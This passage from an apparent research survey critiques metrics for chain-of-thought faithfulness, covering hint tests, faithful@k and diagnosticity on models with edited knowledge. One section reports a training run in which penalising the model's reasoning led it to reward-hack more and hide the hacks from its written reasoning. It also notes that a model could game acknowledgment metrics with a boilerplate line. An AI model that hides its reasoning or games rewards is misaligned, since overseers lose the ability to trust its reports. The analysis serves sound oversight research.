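In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava make the more basic objection that a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many components at once, so a short summary in ordinary sentences has to leave things out.

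The distinction is sound, but the hint test ignores it. The Sonnet judge's standard fails both a chain that omits the professor and one that claims the model reached B independently, though only the second contains a false account of how the model reached its answer. The two would be easy to count separately.

Part of their evidence comes from other tests. With the professor hint on easy science questions, Gemma 3-4B produced 1,181 reasoning chains that led to the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint. Replacing the chain with three dots changed the answer in 531 of them, or 45%. The reasoning evidently affected the answer in those cases, but this does not show whether it was an honest account of how the model reached that answer.

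They also measured how much of the hint's effect passes through the chain. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model sees question x and chain c. Let xₕ be the question with the hint, and cₕ the chain that the model wrote after seeing the hint. Then

direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c).

The indirect effect is measured by giving the model a chain that it wrote with the hint in view, but not the hint itself. For the professor hint, the effect was clearly different from zero in all three small models and on all three datasets, even though the chains did not acknowledge the professor. The results were less uniform elsewhere. In Qwen3-32B with metadata hints, for example, the indirect effect was negative, meaning that the chains made the hinted answer less likely.

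This is good evidence that such chains affect the answer, but weak evidence that they are faithful, because a chain that invents an argument for B will also push a reader, human or model, towards B. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, a model influenced by a hint reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay unobstructed. A reader would see a bad argument and have no idea why the model made it. Some of the effect may also come from chains that state their conclusion, which a model can copy, as Garcia found with answer lines.

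The judge was also unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava used a fairly small model, gpt-oss-20b, to detect acknowledgments, and its verdicts matched their own labels on 80 of 100 chains. But only 16 of the 100 chains acknowledged the hint, so a judge that always answered "no" would have been right 84 times. The judge found five of the 16 and reported nine others by mistake. Its total of 14 was close to the true number even though most of its positive verdicts were wrong. GPT-4o made only one false report but found just four of the 16. Zaman and Srivastava's conclusions held when they repeated the tests with dots and with unlearning on chains that contained no words from the hint, but the acknowledgment rates remain doubtful.

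### More samples

If models leave out the hint only for brevity, a chain that mentions it should turn up sooner or later. Zaman and Srivastava therefore sampled 128 chains per question and computed *faithful@k*, the probability that at least one of k chains acknowledges the hint. Suppose n of the sampled chains lead to the hinted answer and c of those acknowledge the hint. With C(a, b) as the number of ways to choose b items from a,

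faithful@k = average over questions of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)].

If 10 of 100 chains acknowledge the hint, the score is 0.10 for one sample and 0.84 for 16.

With the professor hint, the score for Gemma 3-4B rose to almost 0.9 at 16 samples, while two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-square hints, extra samples made little difference to the small models' scores. Among the larger models, Qwen3-32B improved with all three hints, but most with the professor hint, and Llama 3.3-70B improved mainly with the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

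More samples also give more chances for an incidental mention, as with inserted words. Zaman and Srivastava anticipate a version of this objection, that the metric picks out a few lucky samples, and give three answers. First, they point to the indirect effect, which shows that a hint can influence the answer through chains that don't acknowledge it. But this doesn't make those chains honest, as the "electrical path" example illustrates. Second, they say the score would not rise steadily with k if faithful chains occurred at random. But the score can't fall as k grows, and it rises steadily for any model with a fixed chance of acknowledging the hint. Third, they argue that random acknowledgments should produce similar growth for every hint, whereas only the professor hint produced a steep rise.

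That is not persuasive, because the hints had different acknowledgment rates to begin with. The next table shows how often at least one of 16 chains would acknowledge the professor hint if each chain did so independently at the single-answer rate. The expected figure is an average over the three datasets.

| Model | Single answer, range over datasets | Expected for 16 samples | Reported for 16 samples |
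|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 17–20% | 96% | close to 90% |
| Llama 3-8B | 1–8% | 41% | below 50% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0–6% | 29% | below 50% |

With the metadata hint, Gemma acknowledged the hint in less than 1% of single answers, so we would expect at least one of 16 samples to acknowledge it only about 10% of the time. The differences between the curves are therefore roughly what chance would produce given the different single-answer rates. This calculation is crude, because the single answers came from runs without randomness and faithful@k leaves out questions on which too few samples switched. Still, the growth in faithful@k seems to add little information beyond the single-answer rate.

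Errors by the judge accumulate in the same way. The judge wrongly found an acknowledgment in about 11% of the chains that had none. If such errors were independent, a model that never acknowledged a hint would score about 0.84 with 16 samples. The flat curves for metadata and black squares show that this did not happen for every hint, but a model can easily mention a professor's opinion in passing, and a judge is most likely to misclassify passing mentions.

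A model that acknowledges the professor in one chain out of five can at least report the influence, and its omissions in the other four do not follow a fixed rule. An auditor who reads only one chain will still miss the hint four times out of five.

### Longer reasoning and completeness

Longer chains raise the same difficulty. Zaman and Srivastava cite work by Chua and Evans in which models trained to reason at length acknowledged hints more often. This may support their view, as they claim, but longer chains also have more chances to mention a hint incidentally. If each sentence had a 1% chance of mentioning the hint for no particular reason, a chain of 10 sentences would mention it about 10% of the time and a chain of 200 sentences about 87% of the time. A judge that assesses dependence on the hint should be less vulnerable to this than a word search. To measure how much of the improvement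 is real, researchers would need the rate of mentions in equally long chains that the hint did not affect.

Length is also a poor measure of how much a chain reveals. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025) score acknowledgment of the hint together with "verbosity", which, despite its name, measures whether the reasoning sets out everything needed to solve the task. A 50-word chain that covers each relevant fact would score higher than a 500-word chain that keeps restating the question. They treat monitorability, or how well an outside observer can follow what a model is doing, as separate from faithfulness, and Young notes that the two can diverge.

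Scoring completeness is useful because the hint test looks only at the one influence the researcher planted and ignores the rest of the reasoning. However, a list of what the task requires doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. If a model follows the professor's hint and then writes out a textbook argument for B, its reasoning could look complete without mentioning the hint that decided the answer. High completeness can't make up for that omission, so it is better to report the two scores separately than to rely on their combination.

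### Penalties on the written reasoning

All of these measures depend on what a model writes, and training can change that without improving the underlying behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example from one of Google's own training runs. A penalty for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score in training without doing the task as intended, had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

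*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

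If the signs of hacking are proportional to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 89 were open and 11 silent. By the end there were 126, about 80 open and 46 silent. Silent hacks had roughly quadrupled, while open ones had fallen by only about 10%. Hacking-related words fell much more, which suggests that the model also became less explicit about the hacks it still mentioned, although Google may have counted words and hacks in ways that aren't directly comparable.

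A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. An acknowledgment rate would have shown the change by falling from 88.8% to 63.6%, because its denominator is based on what the model did rather than what it wrote. Researchers could therefore calculate that rate only because they could recognise hacks from the solutions.

In a similar Google run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the most likely cause, though we can't tell from a single pair of runs how large the effect would be in other models.

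Rewarding acknowledgments instead of penalising them would push models to write more of them. Zaman and Srivastava worry that developers will train models to mention planted hints without making them any more likely to disclose real influences. A model could learn to begin every chain of thought with "I have taken the suggestion in the prompt into account", and a test that looks only at cases where the hint worked would give it a perfect score.

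## Testing the metrics on models with edited knowledge

A researcher who plants a hint knows one thing that influenced the model's answer. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. To measure it, the researcher also has to know which explanation in each pair is faithful. One way to get such pairs is to change a fact that the model relies on, so that the researcher knows the reason for its answer.

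### Diagnosticity

This way of scoring metrics comes from Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, who noticed that metrics could contradict each other. For one short film review, one metric ranked LIME's attribution first of four and another ranked it last. For a metric F and two explanations u and v, their formula is

D(F) = P(F(u) > F(v) | u is more faithful than v).

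Deciding which explanation is more faithful is the difficult part, because researchers don't agree on how to measure faithfulness. Chan and colleagues settled for pairs that were very probably in the right order, each consisting of attributions from a real method and random numbers. They showed that if each pair is in the right order with probability above 1 − ε, the estimate is off by less than ε. They assumed that ε was small but could not measure it.

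Comparison with random numbers is also a weak test, because a metric that distinguishes real attributions from noise may still not distinguish good attributions from mediocre ones. The method doesn't work for explanations in words, because random text is not an explanation.

### Two edits with the same answer

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, found that models with edited knowledge are a better source of unfaithful explanations. Suppose a researcher edits one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another copy to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital of France. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, while the opposite is true of the explanation that names London. Both explanations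 are false, equally fluent and consistent with the same answer, so a metric can't separate them by correctness or style.

With M as one edited copy, and eᵢ and eᵢ′ as the faithful and unfaithful explanations for question i of n, causal diagnosticity is

D(F) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[F(eᵢ, M) > F(eᵢ′, M)].

Zaman and Srivastava built four tasks on this principle:

- *Fact-checking:* The model learns that Rihanna is a researcher, or that she is a lawyer, and has to say whether she is a singer.
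- *Analogies:* The model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". The answer is France whether Paris is the capital or just a city there.
- *Counting:* The model counts the fruits among a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit. The answer stays at two if the countertop becomes a fruit and the grape becomes furniture.
- *Multi-hop reasoning:* The model says whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, who had three children. The edits give Genghis Khan seven children or eleven, instead of sixteen.

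In their main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the model's knowledge only in a loose sense. They left its weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, with an instruction to use it. They also used explanations written in advance to bring out the difference between the two copies, rather than ones the model wrote itself.

They tested seven metrics: the counterfactual test, Lanham and colleagues' four corruption tests, CC-SHAP, and simulatability, which here means how much an explanation helps another model predict the answer. CC-SHAP appears twice in the table because it can score both a chain of thought and an explanation given after the answer. Each cell shows the result for Qwen2.5-7B, then for Gemma 2-9B.

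| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
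| CC-SHAP, later explanation | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Counterfactual test | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

Zaman and Srivastava compare these scores with 0.5, the score expected from guessing. No metric scored significantly above 0.5 in all eight cases. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.5 in every case, but the difference was significant in only five and never exceeded 0.11.

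On multi-hop reasoning, no metric did significantly better than guessing. That task had only 200 questions, so a metric needed a score of about 0.57 to count as significant, and the test could have missed one that was modestly better than guessing. In two side experiments on the same task, CC-SHAP reached 0.575 when Qwen wrote the explanations, and paraphrasing reached 0.615 on a 72-billion-parameter model.

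### A score that depends on the set-up

The filler test had both the best and the worst chain-of-thought results on fact-checking. It ranked 82% of the pairs correctly on Qwen and 28% on Gemma. On Gemma it did much worse than guessing, usually ranking the unfaithful explanation above the faithful one.

Zaman and Srivastava's other experiments suggest that model family doesn't determine whether the test is suitable. The next table starts with the 0.82 result and shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

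| Filler test on fact-checking | Diagnosticity |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, main set-up | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2-9B instead | 0.28 |
| Instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 |
| Facts edited in the weights instead of the prompt | 0.46 |
| Explanations written by the model | 0.48 |

Every change brings the score below 0.5. The Gemma model had instruction training too, so that training may matter more than the model family.

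The test's design may explain why it is so fragile. Once dots replace the text, the model receives almost the same input for both explanations in a pair. The filler score therefore depends on which explanation had moved the model's confidence further from its level with the dots. The new fact also stays in the prompt throughout. If the model has already used that fact, an explanation that repeats it adds little, so removing the faithful explanation may change the model's confidence less than removing one that contradicts the prompt.

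The counting task results fit this account. On instruction-trained Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, paraphrasing scored 0.74, 0.85 and 0.94, while the filler test scored 0.33, 0.20 and 0.08, so the two scores sum to roughly 1 for each model. As with GPT-2's all-or-nothing results, stability raises the paraphrasing score and lowers the filler score. If the model's confidence is simply steadier when the explanation agrees with the prompt, the model will therefore score very high on paraphrasing and very low on the filler test.

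### Ties and continuous scores

The zeros in the bottom rows arise because the formula counts ties as failures. It credits a metric only if the faithful explanation scores strictly higher, and yes-or-no metrics very often produce ties.

In the counterfactual test, inserting a random adjective usually leaves the answer unchanged, so both explanations pass. If the answer does change, both probably fail, because they predate the insertion and neither would contain the new adjective. Simulatability ties because both explanations support the same answer by design, so another model can predict that answer from either one. To tell Berlin from London, that model would have to predict the answer to a further question, such as which city is the capital of France. The zeros are therefore almost no evidence of how simulatability performs when researchers test it on new questions, as Pres and colleagues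 did.

A baseline of 0.5 is fair only if ties are rare. Suppose a yes-or-no metric carries no information and passes each explanation independently with probability a. It ranks a pair correctly with probability

a(1 − a),

which is never more than 0.25. If it passes 2% of explanations, it scores about 0.02. Counting each tie as half a success would bring any such metric back to 0.5, and so would breaking ties at random. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately would be better still, because 0.01 could mean 1% wins and 99% ties, or 1% wins and 99% losses.

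Zaman and Srivastava also compared yes-or-no and continuous versions of the corruption tests. Like CCT, the continuous version uses the change in the answer's probability, so it rarely produces a tie. These are the results for Qwen on fact-checking:

| Test | Yes or no | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.030 | 0.752 |
| Filler tokens | 0.008 | 0.824 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.074 | 0.493 |
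| Paraphrasing | 0.278 | 0.561 |

The continuous version scored higher in all 16 combinations of test and task, by 0.28 to 0.82. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that continuous metrics are more diagnostic. That is probably true, but the figures make the advantage look much larger than it is. Adding a tiny random number to each yes-or-no score would also remove the ties and raise a test's result from near zero to about 0.5. The continuous version of the mistake test scored 0.42 higher than the yes-or-no version but was still no better than chance. Of the 16 continuous scores, five were below 0.5, nine were between 0.50 and 0.61, and only the two highest in the table above were clearly better.

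Only some later work has followed the recommendation. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses continuous versions because yes-or-no results are too coarse. *CASE* (2026), which trains models to reason more faithfully, still reports the share of 500 answers that change when dots replace the reasoning. Ties matter less there because an average over 500 questions can differ between two models even if most individual comparisons would tie. Near-zero diagnosticity is a reason not to use a yes-or-no score on single explanations, but it doesn't rule out comparing averages.

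### Checking the edits

All of these results depend on the edits having worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this with perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. An edited model should assign lower perplexity to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. This was true of nearly every pair in fact-checking, fewer in multi-hop reasoning and counting, and fewer than half in analogies. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the new facts in the analogies conflicted with what the models had already learned about famous capitals.

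CC-SHAP's scores of 0.90 and 0.94 on Gemma, the highest in the main results, both come from the analogy task. They may show that CC-SHAP is very good at this task, or that it reliably rated explanations with the wrong label higher.

Perplexity is a weak check even when the edits pass it. If the prompt states that Rihanna is a researcher, a sentence that repeats this will be unsurprising whether or not the model used the fact to answer. Comparing perplexities would score a diagnosticity close to 1 on fact-checking, far above any of the seven metrics, but it wouldn't show why the model gave its answer, so a high score on this benchmark is not enough to validate a metric.

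Removing the new fact and checking whether the answer changes would be a stronger test. That can work for fact-checking, where the unedited model should output that Rihanna is a singer. But in the other three tasks, the right answer is the same before and after the edit. A model that still used the original number of children, sixteen, would also answer that more people are related to Genghis Khan, and neither of the two explanations would faithfully describe how it reached that answer.

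When Qwen wrote its own explanations instead of being given prewritten ones, the metrics generally scored lower, and on analogies and counting it often failed to mention the edited facts. Zaman and Srivastava argue that prewritten explanations are still a good substitute, because scores with the two kinds of explanation had correlations of 0.90 to 0.99. But those correlations come mostly from two metrics that score near zero with either kind. On fact-checking, the correlation is 0.90 over all eight rows and −0.40 without those two metrics. Removing them also lowers the fact-checking correlation between scores with facts in the prompt and scores with facts edited in the weights, from 0.91 to about −0.37.

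### What a low score proves

Wrong labels pull any metric towards 0.5. Suppose a metric ranks a share A of pairs correctly, never ties, and a share e of the pairs carry reversed labels. Its measured diagnosticity is

A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e.

A metric that is right 90% of the time would score 0.82 if 10% of the labels were reversed, and 0.58 if 40% were. If half were reversed, every metric would score 0.5. The edits did badly on analogies, so a score near 0.5 there is poor evidence against a metric.

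A low score on fact-checking is more informative, because the edits at least passed their check. The 0.28 for the filler test on Gemma is good evidence that the test can score an unfaithful explanation above a faithful one when the model already has the relevant fact available. It is weaker evidence about chains of thought that a model writes itself and needs in order to solve the problem, which are what the corruption tests are meant for. The models were also small. Zaman and Srivastava tried four of the metrics on models with up to 72 billion parameters and found no general trend with size. The paraphrasing metric's score, for instance, rose with size on counting but fell from 0.71 to 0.40 on analogies.

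The instability is the most useful result. The filler test passed validation on base Qwen but failed on the instruction-trained version, so researchers who each tested only one of these models would have reported opposite results.

### Explanations written without the needed information

An older way to get unfaithful explanations is to withhold information from the model that writes them. In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) studied a model that decides whether a sentence fits a picture. A separate model wrote the explanations, normally from the picture, the sentence and the answer. To make the explanations unfaithful, the researchers gave this second model only one of the three.

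The paper's own metric rewrites the sentence according to the explanation and checks whether the model's answer changes as the explanation implies. If the explanation is "The dog is an animal", then "The dog is barking at the girl" becomes "The animal is barking at the girl", and the model should still accept it. This metric scored normal explanations at 0.13 and the three kinds written with less information between −0.25 and −0.06. An adjusted version of simulatability got one comparison wrong, scoring explanations written from the answer alone (0.068) above normal ones (0.047).

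A metric can pass this test by measuring only how plausible an explanation is. Sia and colleagues included two measures of how closely an explanation resembles a human-written one. Neither uses the model, yet both ranked the normal explanations above all the deprived ones. An explanation of a picture by a writer who never saw it is implausible, among other faults, so a measure of plausibility will score it low. The Berlin and London explanations make a harder test because they are equally plausible.

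### Human labels

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains over 1,000 individually labeled chains of thought from four models, on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two annotators marked more than 300 of them as unfaithful. These examples occurred naturally, so they avoid the artificiality of edited facts.

However, the annotators could see only the text. Shen and colleagues state that a model's internal reasoning is unobservable, and they use visible signs as a substitute, most often skipped steps and selective explanations. Of the chains marked unfaithful, 58% were classed as "spurious reasoning chains", whose steps don't connect properly to the question or the answer. But a model may have reasoned that badly, in which case the chain is faithful. Conversely, a fluent chemistry explanation that hides the model's use of a professor's hint would probably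 be marked faithful. The annotators' kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 offers little reassurance on this point, since it measures agreement on the final labels, after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't settle.

Shen and colleagues then tried 11 ways of detecting the unfaithful chains. They scored each by F1, which combines the share of unfaithful chains a method finds with the share of the chains it flags that are unfaithful. An LLM judge that assessed the whole chain beat the mistake test in 15 of 16 combinations of model and subject. This would be expected if the labels describe how a chain reads, because the judge and the annotators read the same text. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* questions whether people can judge the faithfulness of modern models' reasoning at all.

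Even so, Angdembay and colleagues used the labels to find a problem with a metric that deletes one step at a time and counts a chain as more faithful if the answer's probability moves more. The metric ranked a faithful chain above an unfaithful one with a probability of 0.349, well below chance. Among chains with correct answers, those labelled faithful scored 0.23 on average, compared with 0.41 for those labelled post-hoc. The researchers suggest that a model that really solved the problem can work out the missing step again, so deleting it barely changes the answer's probability.

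A fault in the metric is a more likely explanation for this reversal than bad labels. The reversal also appeared in a separate set of chains that Angdembay and colleagues labelled by testing experimentally whether the answer depended on a hint. They also cite similar below-chance results by Gur-Arieh and colleagues on other constructed cases.

Constructed cases can mislead too. Angdembay and colleagues had seven models pick an answer first and then write reasoning to justify it, a common way to produce unfaithful chains on demand. Detectors trained on the models' activations in these cases did not carry over to the chains that annotators had labelled, while detectors trained on hidden hints did so only for some models and sources. A metric that catches reasoning a model was told to fake may therefore miss unfaithful reasoning that arises without such instructions.

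### Models with a known difference

Researchers can also compare whole models instead of single explanations. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) first used an outside criterion to decide which of two models was more faithful, Qwen3-8B or a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It then compared them on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. One of its metrics differed significantly between the models but ranked them in the wrong order. The correct rankings are weak evidence that the other metrics work, since a metric with no information has an even chance of ranking two models correctly. The models also differ in size and training, so a metric may have measured one of those differences instead of faithfulness.

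Training a model from scratch gives more control. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained small models on a synthetic arithmetic task and varied the error rate in the training data. When the written reasoning in that data had few errors, the models' steps were consistent with each other, and changing a step changed the answer. Past a certain error rate, the steps became less consistent and changing them hardly affected the answer. A consistency metric should detect that shift. But the researchers know only the error rate in the data, and they measured unfaithfulness with tests much like the ones that need validating.

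Plunkett and colleagues' characters could provide a cleaner case, because their decision weights are trained into the model rather than given in the prompt. A researcher could estimate the weights a model uses from its choices, write one explanation that ranks them correctly and another that swaps the top two, and check which one a metric scores higher. Both explanations would be equally plausible.

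### Agreement with judges and with the chain of thought

It takes less work to validate a metric by showing that it agrees with another measure. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for explaining why models make factual errors, along with a metric that rates how faithful such explanations are. The paper reports a correlation of 0.92 between the metric and "human judgments". According to the appendix, these judgments came from five language models prompted to act as expert human annotators, and the human study was small and informal.

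The judges agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.85), but they saw only the prompt, the output and the explanation, sometimes with a chain of thought. None of these shows what happened inside the model. One of the judging prompts in the appendix also lists the metric's own three components as criteria, under almost the same names, so a high correlation with the metric shows mainly that the judges could apply those criteria.

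For example, one of the paper's prompts stated that the capital of Chad had just been renamed Canberra, then asked whether the capital was named Canberra. The model answered no, and the explanation appealed to real-world geography. The judges gave the explanation 2.15 out of 10 because it disregarded the fact in the prompt. But the model had also disregarded that fact, and most likely said no because of real-world geography. The judges therefore seem to have penalized an explanation that accurately described the model's faulty reasoning.

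Bhatia and colleagues' second piece of evidence is a correlation of 0.89 between their explanations and the model's own chain of thought. Using it as evidence assumes that the chain of thought is faithful, which is what metrics like these are meant to test. If a model follows the professor's hint but justifies its answer with a page of chemistry, a false explanation that repeats the chemistry will match the chain of thought better than a true one that cites the hint.

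They also took a good explanation, degraded one component at a time, and found that the score fell. This confirms that the score depends on its components, but not that the components together measure faithfulness. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) is more careful about such evidence. It measures how far existing metrics agree when researchers train models on them, and explicitly does not claim to verify the metrics' validity.
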